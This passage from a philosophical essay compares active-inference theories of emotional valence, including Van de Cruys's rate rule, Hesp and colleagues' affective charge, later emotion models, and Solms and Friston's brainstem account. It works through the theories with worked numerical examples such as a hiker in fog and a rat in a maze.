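Their answer is that agents care about how fast they reduce uncertainty, and exploration can speed this up. An agent cannot reduce its uncertainty by attending to what it already knows or to what it cannot learn, such as the pattern of noise on a screen. It reduces uncertainty fastest with material slightly beyond its present ability. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues call such situations progress niches, and note that a niche disappears as the agent masters it. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of a concertgoer trapped in his seat during a dull symphony. He may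 be bored because he already has the skills to follow everything in the music, or because it is too complex for him to follow, and either way he cannot make progress.

Some behaviour fits this account. Infants look longest at sequences that are neither very simple nor very complex, and rats spend more time in the parts of a maze whose walls are slightly more complex than the ones they preferred before. Van de Cruys adds that monkeys will work for a cue that tells them which reward is coming, even though it doesn't change the reward, and that such cues activate their dopamine neurons as ordinary rewards do. Robots programmed to seek learning progress move by themselves from simple skills to harder ones. These findings support the claim that progress guides exploration. They are much weaker evidence about pleasure, since infants may look longer at something without enjoying it, and the robots'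 behaviour can be explained without supposing that they enjoy anything.

The rule does better with jokes. Van de Cruys argues that a sudden rise in error makes people expect slow progress, so when the punchline resolves the error, progress is much faster than expected and they laugh. Suppose an agent with α at 0.5 expects no change, and its error rises by 20 and then falls by 20. The rise has a valence of −20 and lowers the expected rate of progress to −10, so the fall has a valence of 30. On Joffily and Coricelli's definition, the two valences would be equal in size. Van de Cruys describes an experiment with a similar pattern, in which people showed signs of negative feeling on meeting colour words printed in a conflicting colour, but more positive feeling after solving them than after solving words without a conflict.

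Habituation makes it hard for the rule to explain why an agent would leave the dark room. Suppose an agent that expects error to fall by 10 per moment has learned everything about the room. Nothing changes, so its valence starts at −10, but as it comes to expect less progress, its valence rises to −5, then −2.5, and by the fifth moment −0.6. The agent is bored briefly and then content to stay. Van de Cruys says that no unchanging situation will satisfy an agent that expects some progress, but this holds only while the agent keeps expecting it. To keep the agent out of the room, its expected rate must never fall to zero. He allows that genes may help set the expected rate, and they might give it a minimum. With a minimum of 2, the room would feel bad for as long as the agent stayed. But the agent would then have a built-in appetite for progress that no experience of the room could correct.

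It also matters which errors the agent compares. Van de Cruys borrows an example from Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, in which a robot tries to predict how a leaf will move in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error drops sharply, though it has learned nothing, and if it enjoyed that drop it would have a reason to stare at walls. He therefore proposes that the brain mostly compares errors within one kind of input. Kiverstein and colleagues connect feeling to error reduction across the whole system of agent and environment, so they seem to need a similar restriction. But a strict restriction would make it hard to explain why shutting one's eyes in a crowded street can be a relief.

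### A pain foretold and a welcome surprise

Van de Cruys argues that pain can be unpleasant even when a person knows exactly when it will come and how much it will hurt, because she has predicted it at only one level of her model. A dental patient may expect the pain of the drill, but tissue damage still produces error by violating her body's expectation of remaining intact. No warning can revise that expectation, because an organism that came to expect injury would not survive. He also notes that unpredictable and uncontrollable events cause more stress and anxiety than predictable ones, so prediction does seem to have some effect on how bad things are.

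His reply explains why there is still an error. But he gives it while discussing why expected states are rewarding, before he introduces rates, and under the rate rule a remaining error isn't enough to make the patient feel bad. When the drill touches the nerve, the damage error rises and she feels bad. If the pain then stays constant, the actual reduction is zero, and her valence moves towards zero as she stops expecting improvement. On this rule, someone resigned to unchanging chronic pain would not mind it, so comparing the rate with an expectation only postpones the toothache problem.

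A defender could say that the body permanently expects damage to heal. If it expects the error to fall by a fixed amount each moment, any constant pain is unpleasant, but a mild one is as unpleasant as a severe one. If it instead expects a tenth of the error to clear each moment, a constant pain with an error of 50 has a valence of −5 and one with an error of 20 has a valence of −2. This correctly makes the more severe pain more unpleasant. But the valence of a constant pain is then proportional to the error, which brings back the simple theory Van de Cruys wanted to improve on, that error itself feels bad. The forecast version also fails, because it implies that a patient who correctly predicts no change should feel neutral.

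Unexpected delights raise the opposite problem. Van de Cruys cites some evidence from people and monkeys that the first reaction to surprise is briefly negative, even when the outcome is better than expected. The pleasure would come afterwards, as the prediction errors resolve. But a letter announcing a tax refund and a letter demanding the same sum may be equally surprising and equally quick to understand. If feeling depended only on how fast the readers made sense of their letters, both readers would be equally pleased.

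A theorist can distinguish the two readers only by assuming that they have a standing expectation of having enough money, or the things that money secures. Van de Cruys appeals to such an expectation in answering Gershman and Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be a rare and therefore surprising state for her. He replies that she never lost the expectation of being well fed and providing for her family, and that accepting the ticket fulfils it. He says that evolution has hardwired some such expectations.

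An expectation like this seems hard to distinguish from a need. Evolution can install ordinary predictions. When a mammal swallows the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the bacterium responds to the warmth by preparing for the low oxygen of the intestine, which works because low oxygen usually does follow. The poor woman's expectation of plenty, by contrast, has been wrong for decades, and it has survived because it never served as an estimate of what would happen. Van de Cruys concedes that more work is needed to explain the difference between likely and desired states. He suggests that desired states are more abstract and change more slowly, and that we revise them less easily. But a woman's conviction that she is a failure may also be abstract, lasting and hard to revise, and its confirmation does not please her.

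He gives the better answer elsewhere, that all value derives from an organism keeping itself within the bounds in which it can live. This seems right, but it means that the organism's needs determine which expectations are fixed. Error then measures how far the organism is from meeting them, and does not define what is good for it. This is compatible with active inference, which has always expressed preferences as probabilities, but not with Van de Cruys's claim that valence is "detached from particular utility or motivations". Having such needs still doesn't require a model of one's own actions.

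### Whether the feeling needs skilled action

Van de Cruys defines valence without reference to action. He treats arousal and the tendency to act as responses to an unexpected change in error, so valence comes before anything an animal might do in response, such as moving, looking away or dropping a line of thought. He does use action to explain why people seek out errors they can reduce, because what they can reduce depends partly on what they can do. He also treats control as one more kind of prediction. So in a creature that acts, its abilities will help to set the expected rate of error reduction. The agent in the table, though, had no policies and calculated its expected rate only from past falls in error.

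To have an expected rate of progress, a system needs a record of its own progress, which the curve-fitting program lacked. If we add one, again with α at 0.5, the program's valence is 37.5, then −9.4, then −11.7 as its error falls by 37.5, 9.4 and 2.3. Its valence is therefore negative after the first step, whereas Joffily and Coricelli's definition makes it positive. Adding the record takes one line of code, so very simple systems can still have valence under this rule.

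Fernández Velasco and Loev give action a larger role, treating a feeling as both an appraisal and a set of policies. When a bear appears in the forest, the brain predicts rising error, which feels bad, and the same model that attributes the bad feeling to the bear prepares the person to run. The policies can be purely mental, as when someone who feels she is forgetting something before a trip goes through her packing in her head. But the valence of the feeling is only the forecast of how error will change, and a brain could forecast that without choosing anything. They argue that any organism that estimates precision implicitly expects its errors to fall at a certain rate. An organism can estimate the precision of what it sees without having a plan, so on their account a full feeling involves policies, but its valence need not.

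Kiverstein and colleagues explicitly tie valence to action. They disagree with Van de Cruys and with Joffily and Coricelli about what has valence, attributing it to affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers to a creature with particular skills. An apple on the desk is inviting to a hungry person until she bites into it and finds it rotten. They also describe whole situations as having valence, and it is this valence that they explain by the rate of error reduction. The agent feels the rate in its body as readiness to act, being drawn towards some things and repelled by others. It feels good when it is reducing error faster than expected.

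If that is right, a creature with no possible actions could not have valence, because nothing could attract or repel it. Having valence would not require actually moving, since the bored concertgoer stays in his seat and his readiness to leave is part of how the boredom feels. Their case rests mostly on examples of skilled agents, such as a novice who joins a swimming class that is too advanced for him, feels out of place and wants to leave. Feeling and readiness to act do occur together in such people, but the examples fit equally well with Van de Cruys's order of events, in which the slow progress feels bad and the wish to leave follows. Deciding between the two views would require a creature that could make progress but had no skills to act on it.

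Kiverstein and colleagues also propose that the feeling helps an agent choose what to do next. An agent whose errors are falling more slowly than expected should lose some confidence in its current policies and consider others, while an agent that is progressing well should rely on them more. People who ignore such feelings may therefore persist too long with a failing plan, or abandon one that is working. On this account, valence causes the change in confidence, and it can do so only in an agent that has policies.

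## Valence as confidence in one's own plans

Kiverstein and colleagues hold that feeling good leads an agent to rely more on what it is already doing. In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) identify the feeling with that reliance. In their theory, an agent chooses what to do using an action model, which forecasts the results of its possible actions, and it also estimates how far it can trust that model. They call this estimate subjective fitness and treat valence as an inference from it. The agent feels good when its trust is high or rising and bad when its trust is low or falling.

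One attraction of the theory is that it gives prediction errors a sign. A parcel that arrives a day early and a parcel that never arrives both violate expectations, and the divergence between prediction and outcome is a positive number in both cases. Joffily and Coricelli take the sign from whether free energy (F) is rising or falling. Hesp and colleagues take it from whether new evidence favours plans the agent rated well or plans it rated badly.

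### Adding parts until valence appears

Hesp and colleagues present their theory as a series of generative models, each containing the one before. The simplest covers only perception and has a prior over hidden causes and a likelihood, like the model of the woman at the window. The next also represents how hidden causes change, so the agent can anticipate that a wet pavement will dry. In the third, the changes depend on what the agent does, so the agent can forecast what would happen under each policy and score that policy.

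The fourth model adds an estimate of how much to trust the scores. The fifth adds a slower level on top, which uses states of feeling good or bad to predict how much to trust the scores.

| Model | What it adds | What the agent can now do | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A prior and a likelihood | Infer what caused an input | Not definable |
| Anticipation | How hidden causes change | Predict later inputs | Not definable |
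| Action | Policies, each with a score G | Choose among futures | No estimate of confidence that could change |
| Confidence | The precision of the scores, γ | Rely more or less on its scores | Definable as a change in γ |
| Valence states | A slower level that predicts γ | Begin a task already confident or doubtful | Definable, and the agent represents it |

By Hesp and colleagues' definition, valence therefore enters at the fourth step. A theorist could compute the same number at the third step from the policies' scores and probabilities, but the number would not describe a change in anything the agent keeps track of. The first two models have free energy and can reduce it, so they have valence by Joffily and Coricelli's definition but not by Hesp and colleagues'.

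### Scoring plans and choosing among them

Expected free energy, G, has two parts:

G(π) = D[*q*(*o* | π) ‖ *p*(*o*)] + E[H[*p*(*o* | *s*)]], or risk plus ambiguity

π is a policy, and the agent adds up the right-hand side over the future steps that the policy covers. In the first term, *q*(*o* | π) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the policy, and *p*(*o*) is the distribution of observations it prefers. In the second, H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is high when a given state of the world could produce many different observations.

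Suppose a hiker in fog has two paths to a mountain hut. She wants to arrive before dark, and her preferences give that a probability of 0.95. If she thinks the ridge path will get her there in time with probability 0.9, its risk is 0.02. If she gives the valley path a probability of only 0.3, its risk is 1.50. Suppose that adding ambiguity and the later steps brings the totals to 1 for the ridge and 3 for the valley.

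The agent turns the scores into probabilities twice, before and after it considers the evidence about each policy:

prior: π₀ = σ(ln E − γG)

posterior: π = σ(ln E − F − γG)

E stands for the agent's habits, the probability it gives each policy regardless of the circumstances. The E in the formula for G is different and denotes an average. The function σ raises *e* to the power of each entry and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. F is the variational free energy of the observations so far under each policy, so it is high for a policy that explains them badly. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes the same combination, in which lower F and G make a policy more probable.

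The precision γ sets how strongly the scores influence the agent's choice of plan. The agent ignores the scores when γ is zero, relying on habit and evidence, and almost always chooses the plan with the lowest G when γ is very high.

Affective charge compares the two sets of probabilities:

AC = (π₀ − π) · G

The dot means that the agent multiplies the difference for each policy by that policy's G and adds the results. AC is the average score of its plans before the evidence minus the average score after it. Lower scores are better, so AC is positive when the evidence moves probability towards the better plans. (One figure caption in the paper prints the opposite sign, which would give such evidence negative valence.) The model stores confidence as β, the inverse of γ, and subtracts AC from β in a single pass of the update, so a positive AC raises the precision γ and a negative one lowers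 it.

### Two pieces of evidence in the fog

Suppose the hiker has no habits that favour either path, and her precision starts at 1. Before any evidence, she gives the ridge a probability of 0.88 and the valley 0.12. She sets off along what she thinks is the ridge.

If she comes to a cairn like those on the ridge, the ridge policy explains it perfectly (F = 0) and the valley policy less well (F = 2). The probability of the ridge policy rises to 0.98, and the average score of her plans falls from 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 3 = 1.24 to 1.04, which gives a charge of +0.20. If she comes instead to a river, which is found only in the valley, the figures might be F = 4 for the ridge and F = 0 for the valley. The original probabilities then swap, to 0.12 for the ridge and 0.88 for the valley, the average score rises to 2.76, and the charge is −1.52.

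| Situation | G | F | Prior | Posterior | AC | New precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.98, 0.02 | +0.20 | 1.25 |
| River | 1, 3 | 4, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.88 | −1.52 | 0.40 |
| Evidence equally odd on both paths | 1, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0 | 1 |
| Both paths equally good | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Only one path | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

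With two policies, AC is the difference between their scores multiplied by the rise in the probability of the better policy. The cairn raises the probability of the ridge policy by 0.10 and the scores differ by 2, so AC is 0.20.

The simpler form also shows that the hiker's AC could fall much further than it could rise. She had already given the ridge a probability of 0.88, so the best possible evidence could add only 0.12, whereas the river could take nearly all of it away. A wider gap between the scores would not allow a larger rise, because she would have started out even surer of the better path. With two policies, equal habits and a precision of 1, AC can never exceed about 0.28, but its fall is limited only by the gap between the scores. A large positive charge is possible only if the agent had given the better plan a low probability. If the hiker's habits had favoured the valley by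 nine to one, proof that she was on the ridge would have produced an AC of 1.10. Nine equally poor valley paths in place of one would have had the same effect.

An agent also cannot expect a positive charge. Averaged over the evidence it expects to receive, its posterior equals its prior, since otherwise it should have changed its mind already. Its expected charge is therefore zero, which is close to what Van de Cruys accepts for his own rule. So the pleasure of looking forward to a good dinner must come from something other than the charge.

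### Why one policy is not enough

As the last two rows of the table illustrate, AC is zero whenever a system has only one policy or gives all its policies the same score. With one policy, the prior and posterior probabilities are both 1, so AC = (1 − 1)G = 0 for any G. With many policies that share a score *c*, AC is *c* times the sum of the prior probabilities minus *c* times the sum of the posterior ones, and both sums are 1. AC is undefined for a system without policies, because it has no G.

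Bacteria regulate themselves successfully and minimise free energy without comparing plans. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, which uses affective charge in a theory of desire, points out that a bacterium's receptors drive its molecular motor directly, so it cannot delay a movement or choose a different one. Honeybees, by contrast, can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying to the food it indicates. Krupnik attributes affective charge only to systems that plan in this way, though the plans may concern covert actions such as selective attention.

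The same algebra shows that the charge does not change if every plan gets better or worse by the same amount. A tax refund that makes all of someone's plans slightly easier, and a tax demand that makes them all slightly harder, would both leave it at zero. The formula uses one set of scores for both terms and measures how probability moves among plans, so a change in the scores counts only if it later leads to such a movement. This seems a weakness, because people seem to be pleased by refunds before they have thought of anything to spend them on. Their pleasure therefore does not seem to depend on the refund bringing a particular plan, like a holiday, within reach.

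Steady pain is also a problem for this account. A toothache that nothing can relieve makes every plan worse without favouring any. A defender could plausibly reply that pain always favours some plans over others, such as lying still or thinking about something else, but then the bad feeling should stop once the sufferer has settled on lying still.

### The animal that knows exactly what to do

In Hesp and colleagues' theory, valence reflects an agent's confidence in the model that scores its plans, which is different from certainty about which plan to follow. They give the example of an animal fleeing from a predator, which is certain what to do and still feels bad. The posterior over plans depends on habits and evidence as well as on the scores, and affective charge changes only the weight of the scores.

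The hiker illustrates the difference. She gave the ridge a probability of 0.88 before the river and gives the valley 0.88 after it, so she is still just as sure of her path. Yet her charge is −1.52, and her precision has dropped to 0.40. An animal may also be certain because it has a strong inborn tendency to flee. If that tendency favours fleeing by 19 to 1 and fleeing scores better by 2, the animal will give fleeing a probability of 0.98 even at a precision of 0.40.

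This explains how certainty and bad feeling can occur together, but the formula may not always produce the bad feeling. The hiker feels bad because the evidence shifts her toward the plan with the worse score. Once the animal has seen the predator, flight is its best plan. As it runs, the evidence that it is running matches the scores, so the charge should be slightly positive. The negative charge has to come earlier, when the predator disrupts the animal's plan to keep grazing, and only if the animal still scores its plans as it did before the predator appeared.

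After that moment, something else must keep the feeling bad for the rest of the chase. The natural candidate is the fifth model's slower level, where the animal can go on believing that it is in a bad state. That level would also have to explain why a cornered animal feels afraid. If all the animal's options are equally hopeless, its charge is zero, and according to the model it should feel neutral unless the slower level carries over the fear from when escape was still possible.

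### A rat in a T-shaped maze

The slower level contains valence states, each with a different expected confidence. If β is 0.5 in the good state and 2 in the bad one, an agent that gives the good state a probability of 0.9 expects a β of 0.65, so its precision is 1/0.65, or about 1.54. An agent that gives the good state a probability of 0.1 expects a β of 1.85, so its precision is about 0.54. A positive charge is evidence for the good state, and a negative charge for the bad one. The agent infers how it feels from how its plans have been going, and this inference sets its confidence before the next task begins.

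Hesp and colleagues tested this on a simulated rat in a maze. One arm of the maze holds food and the other a shock, and a cue in a separate place shows which arm has the food. The rat's preferences assign a high probability to food and a low probability to the shock. It can enter an arm straight away or visit the cue first. The food stays on the same side for 32 trials, which the rat can learn. At first it checks the cue on every trial, but once it has come to expect the food on that side, it stops checking and goes directly to the food.

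A simplified calculation shows why. Let food be worth 2 per move, the shock −4 and everything else 0, and let a trial have two moves, with the rat staying in whichever arm it enters. A rat that checks first spends one move on the cue and one on the food, for a total of 2. A rat that goes directly to the arm it thinks more likely, with probability *p*, can expect 2 × (2*p* − 4(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.5 that comes to −2, and at *p* = 0.95 it is 3.4. The direct route becomes the better plan once *p* passes 0.83. Both plans reveal where the food is, so information makes no difference to the comparison. (The numbers are for illustration and do not come from the simulation.)

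Confidence then affects how consistently the rat takes the better plan. At *p* = 0.9 the direct route is worth 2.8 and checking is worth 2. If these are the only two plans and the rat has no habits, a confident rat with a precision of 1.54 goes directly 77 per cent of the time, and a doubtful rat with a precision of 0.54 does so 61 per cent of the time. At *p* = 0.7, where checking is better, the confident rat checks 92 per cent of the time and the doubtful rat 70 per cent. Positive valence therefore makes the rat follow its own judgement more consistently, which helps if the judgement is sound, and it increases risk-taking only when the risky plan already scores better.

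After the 32 trials, Hesp and colleagues reverse the context, so that the food is in the other arm. The rat's confident plan now leads to the shock, its charge turns negative, and it goes back to acting cautiously and checking the cue. They compare a rat that has the level of valence states with one that doesn't. The rat without them can revise its confidence only in response to what happens within a trial, and it begins each trial at the same default level. The other rat carries its confidence from one trial to the next, so it begins a trial already trusting its plans after a run of successes, or already doubting them after a mistake following the reversal.

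Carrying confidence forward from one trial to the next helps the rat when one failure makes another more likely, as it does after a reversal. If each trial were independent of the last, the rat would be better off without a mood. A bad mood could also persist and make the rat keep checking the cue long after the food's new location had become stable.

Hesp and colleagues say the simulation demonstrates face validity, and they present fitting the model to behaviour and neuronal responses as the next step. The simulated rat's preferences affect its valence through G, a clear improvement on Joffily and Coricelli's slot-machine agents, which were indifferent between a dollar and nothing.

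### Better than expected, without a comparison of plans

Some later models keep the preferences and drop the comparison. Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, define valence as

V = ln *p*(*o*) − E[ln *p*(*o*)]

This model defines valence as the utility of what the agent has just observed minus the utility it expected a moment earlier, given the policy it was following. The utility of an observation is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's preferences. Positive valence means that things went better than expected. The model combines valence with arousal, defined as the agent's remaining uncertainty about the state of the world, to place the agent on a circle of named emotions. For instance, high arousal with negative valence counts as anger.

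A person looking for her wallet has preferences that give "wallet in view" a probability of 0.9. If she is sure it is in her coat and expects to see it there with probability 0.95, finding it has a valence of +0.11 and not finding it has a valence of −2.09. If she thinks it is equally likely to be in any of five places, finding it in the first place she looks has a valence of +1.78 and not finding it there has a valence of −0.42.

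Their simulated agents search in this way, moving between connected locations to find an object. An agent that correctly remembers where the object is stays calm throughout. One that is confident but wrong starts calm, becomes angry when the object isn't there, and relaxes when it finds it. When the object is missing altogether, an agent whose model allows for its absence gradually gives up and becomes calm, while one whose model assumes that the object must be somewhere alternates between anger and depression. These emotional patterns are recognisable, and the first three follow fairly directly from the definition. Pattisapu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared any of them with human data.

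This definition handles the two tax letters correctly, since the refund is an observation that the reader prefers and the demand is not. It handles a constant toothache badly, because the sufferer expects the pain, which makes the difference zero. The average valence under the agent's own forecast is always zero, as is the average affective charge.

Pattisapu and colleagues say that their approach "does not directly invoke policy selection". Their expected utility is conditional on a policy, because what the searcher will see depends on where she goes. But the formula needs only a preference and a prediction, so it also works with a single policy, or with a forecast that has nothing to do with the agent's own actions. If a spectator who cannot bet at the slot machine prefers a payout with probability 0.9 and predicts one with probability 0.5, a dollar would have a valence of +1.10 and no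 payout a valence of −1.10, while the spectator's affective charge would be undefined.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, extend this definition to an agent that plans several moves ahead. Their simulated driver chooses sequences of acceleration and steering by their expected free energy. Its valence is how much it prefers its present state and the future it predicts under its current plan, minus the value its last five plans had led it to expect over the same period. Plans that the driver considered and rejected do not affect its valence, whereas in affective charge they supply half of the comparison.

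The simulations covered two scenarios, each run 128 times, with the other driver obeying the rules in half of the runs. In one, an oncoming car either stays in its lane or swerves into the simulated driver's path. If it stays in its lane, valence rises above zero as the car comes nearer and a collision looks less likely. If it swerves, valence falls, then recovers after the driver brakes and steers away. In the other scenario, a car on a side road should give way at a junction. If it does, the driver's valence stays neutral, since everything has happened as expected. If it doesn't, the driver becomes angry on the model's circle of emotions, and ends up relaxed in the runs without a crash.

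When the driver brakes too late, valence rises just before the impact, because the driver now expects a collision at low speed and had previously expected one at high speed. Schumann and colleagues think this is reasonable. It is reasonable as an account of how the situation is changing, but it seems wrong as an account of how it feels to be about to crash. They discuss a more ordinary example of the same problem, in which a driver who expected a clear road is stuck in a traffic jam and is still annoyed after the jam has stopped surprising him. They suggest that a model with slower levels could hold on to the original expectation. They also acknowledge that they have not compared the valence signal with people's feelings, and that valence does not affect how the agent drives in their model.

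The driving model has policies, and its valence depends on what the driver predicts will happen if it carries out its plan. But a driver with only one possible plan would still have valence, because the prospects under that plan could improve or worsen from moment to moment.

*Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of social interaction in which valence is determined first and then influences policies. A person's valence depends on the error in her predictions about herself, multiplied by how much the situation matters to who she takes herself to be, plus a share of the valence she felt in similar situations before. This valence makes some policies more likely than others, so a conversation that goes badly prompts her to repair it or withdraw. The core definition requires a model of oneself, but that model might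 contain nothing about choice. The paper also defines a realised valence, which does refer to action because it measures how well outcomes under the current policy match the expected outcome.

### Confidence as the basis of experience

Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, gives the action model a larger role than Hesp and colleagues do. He proposes that a system is conscious because it estimates how reliable its action model is, from the control of a single movement up to its general ability to keep itself alive and well. He calls this estimate subjective valuation. On this account, an input matters to the system because it affects how much the system should trust its plans. If that is correct, valence requires policies, because without them there would be no good or bad feeling and no subject to have it.

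He describes valence as a controller that works across every kind of task, so a pianist's frustration with one difficult piece need not affect her general sense that she can get things done. In depersonalisation, a disorder in which the world seems flat and unreal, he thinks people lose this general sense, so they don't feel drawn to act on anything.

Deane uses this account to judge which animals are conscious. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, moves about more when it is hungry but searches at random. Hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Deane concludes that nematodes are unlikely to be conscious, because they show no sign of modelling the future results of their actions. The behaviour suggests a difference in planning, but whether it marks a difference in feeling depends on the theory. A supporter of Joffily and Coricelli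 could accept the same observations and still credit the worm with valence.

The hardest cases for Deane are drug experiences in which people report that their self has disappeared. He attributes these experiences to a loosening of the brain's most abstract expectations, which lets through much more sensory prediction error. The person can no longer predict the consequences of her own actions, including mental ones, so she stops seeing herself as the cause of anything. Her confidence in her action model should then collapse, which feels bad according to Hesp and colleagues' theory. Some people report terror when the dissolution is incomplete, but people commonly report bliss when it is complete.

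Deane has two explanations for the bliss. First, preferences lose precision along with the other high-level expectations. He thinks unfulfilled preferences cause suffering in chronic pain, and a preference that no longer matters cannot do this. Second, sensory signals gain precision, which the brain interprets as a sign that it is learning a great deal, so its current policy seems to be going far better than expected. The first explanation accounts for the end of suffering but not for ecstasy, which the second could explain. However, the second attributes a successful policy to a brain that no longer regards itself as able to act.

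Deane replies that the valuation continues even when the sense of being an agent has gone. One person he quotes recalled that sensory input "was not translated into needs, feelings, or acting", which fits a loss of preferences much better than a continuing valuation. Such recollections are weak evidence either way, because the drug had disrupted people's memory and judgement. Deane could still be right if the brain goes on evaluating policies at lower levels, such as where to look next, after the higher levels have stopped representing an agent who chooses them. But if the bliss occurs when the brain is evaluating no policies at any level, confidence in one's plans cannot be what makes it feel good.

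## The brainstem theory of feeling as felt uncertainty

The theories of Hesp and colleagues and of Deane begin with an agent that already has plans to assess, whereas the neuropsychologist Mark Solms begins with the regulation of the body. In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) propose that the basic form of consciousness is affect, which covers feelings such as hunger, fear and pain. They think it arises in the upper brainstem, the top of the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. In their view, it feels bad when uncertainty about meeting the body's needs grows and good when it shrinks. The cortex gives feelings their objects and detail but does not generate them. Solms and Friston base the anatomical claim on patients who have no cortex and on the effects of brainstem damage and stimulation.

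The theory starts with affect because other mental functions, such as perception and learning, can run without consciousness. A complete account of how the brain processes colour would therefore leave open why anyone experiences red. Feelings seem different, and in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms (2019) asks who ever heard of a feeling that its owner cannot feel. He tries to work out what feelings do, hoping that this will also explain why they feel like something.

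### Needs that do not add up

Homeostasis is the process that keeps quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and water within the limits a body needs. Each quantity has a settling point, such as a core temperature between 36.5 and 37.5 °C in humans. Solms and Friston propose that moving away from a settling point feels bad, moving back towards it feels good, and reaching it ends the feeling. On this account, drinking is pleasant while one is thirsty, but being well hydrated feels like nothing in particular. A long-lasting pleasure would require a deficit that kept shrinking for a long time.

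The model predicts the settling point, so any deviation from it counts as a prediction error. Experience cannot revise this prediction, just as it cannot revise the expectation of an intact body in Van de Cruys's account.

Homeostasis isn't sufficient for feeling, however. Solms does not think thermostats are conscious, and he points out that human bodies regulate blood pressure without any feeling. He gives more weight to the fact that complex animals have many needs and cannot trade them off against each other at a fixed rate. *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021), a summary of his book on the theory, gives the example of an animal whose fear is 5 out of 10 and whose sleepiness is 9 out of 10. It would be a mistake for the animal to add these up to a total need of 14 out of 20 and go to sleep. It has to meet each need in its own right, and fear outranks sleepiness in some circumstances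 but not in others. Solms concludes that the brain must treat its needs as different in kind, and he suggests that this is why thirst feels different from fear.

This is a good argument for keeping the needs separate, but it is less clear that each need must have its own feeling. An aircraft has separate gauges for fuel and altitude, and pilots don't add the two readings together, yet the aircraft doesn't feel anything. Solms needs a further step to get from distinct signals to distinct feelings, and he looks for it in what an animal does with the signals.

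### One need at a time

Automatic responses deal with most deviations first. An overheating animal sweats, but if sweating can't cool it enough, it has to do something, such as finding shade. An animal also can't eat and sleep, or turn left and right, at the same time, so it has to put one need first.

According to Solms, this happens in the midbrain, the uppermost part of the brainstem. Error signals from all the needs meet in a small region called the periaqueductal grey. The neighbouring superior colliculi hold a rough map of what is important in the surroundings. Following the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker, Solms describes a mechanism that ranks the needs in light of the opportunities on this map. The animal feels the need ranked highest and responds to the others automatically. For example, a person running from danger may wet himself without thinking about it.

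The winning need then changes how the brain responds to other signals. The reticular activating system, a set of brainstem structures that control arousal, releases chemicals such as noradrenaline and serotonin, which make neurons elsewhere respond more or less strongly to their inputs. In the theory's terms, this adjusts the precision of the neurons' error signals, so that the errors relevant to the winning need have the most influence. A foraging system that depends on dopamine also drives the animal to look for what it lacks. Solms and Friston regard this system, and the needs it serves, as the reason why animals don't settle in a dark room. The animal acts, any remaining error goes back to the periaqueductal grey, and the cycle repeats.

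Solms illustrates the purpose of feeling with a person trying to escape from a room full of carbon dioxide in a burning building. Breathing is normally automatic, because the body has a reliable response to small changes in the blood gases. But this person has never been in a burning building before, and she has no reflex or habit that determines which way to turn. She can use the feeling of suffocation to find her way out, turning back if it grows and continuing if it eases.

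This is why Solms holds that feeling has a function only where outcomes are unpredicted and the animal must choose. He accepts that evolution might in principle produce a huge set of rules for ranking needs in every predictable situation. An animal with such rules would not need feeling in the situations they covered. In a new situation, it has to assess its options as it goes, and feeling provides the assessment.

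On this theory, feeling should fade with mastery, since the aim of learning is to make responses automatic. Solms and Friston describe an ideal state in which the organism makes no errors and has no uncertainty, which they call Nirvana, after Freud's use of the word. Solms says that no real organism could reach it, because its body and surroundings keep changing.

The prediction works well for driving, which is tense for a learner and nearly effortless for someone with years of practice. It works less well for a familiar migraine, which still hurts after the sufferer has settled on lying still. Hesp and colleagues face the same difficulty. Solms could say that her need remains unmet and still requires action, even though no action is available. That is plausible, but it means that the need explains the bad feeling and the choice of action explains little of it.

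### The equation for precision

Solms and Friston simplify free energy so that it depends on a prediction error *e* and its precision ω:

F = ½(ω*e*² − ln ω), where *e* = φ(M) − ψ(Q)

φ(M) is the sensation the organism receives, which depends on its action M. ψ(Q) is the sensation its model predicts, given its beliefs Q about the state of its body and surroundings. The organism can lower F by changing M, which is action, or by changing Q, which is perception. In both cases the size of the change depends on ω multiplied by *e*. (Given this definition of *e*, the printed equations for action and perception have their signs reversed, but the one for precision is correct.)

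The third way to lower F is to change ω itself:

dω/dt = −∂F/∂ω = ½(1/ω − *e*²)

Here 1/ω, the variance, is the average squared error that the organism currently expects, and *e*² is the squared error it is getting. If the errors are larger than expected, ω falls, which means that uncertainty is rising, and the organism feels bad. If they are smaller, ω rises and the organism feels good. The ½ affects only the speed of the change. Without the ln ω in the formula for F, the organism could reduce F simply by setting ω to zero and ignoring all its errors.

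Solms and Friston identify consciousness with this adjustment of precision, not with the signals that precision lets through. The table applies the equation to the person in the burning building, using invented numbers. Her error is the difference between the state of her blood gases and their settling point.

| Moment | Error *e* | Precision ω | Expected 1/ω | Actual *e*² | Rate of change of ω | Influence on action, ω*e* |
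|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary air | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Air gets worse | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.375 | 4 |
| Air stays bad and ω adjusts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Air improves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.375 | 0.5 |

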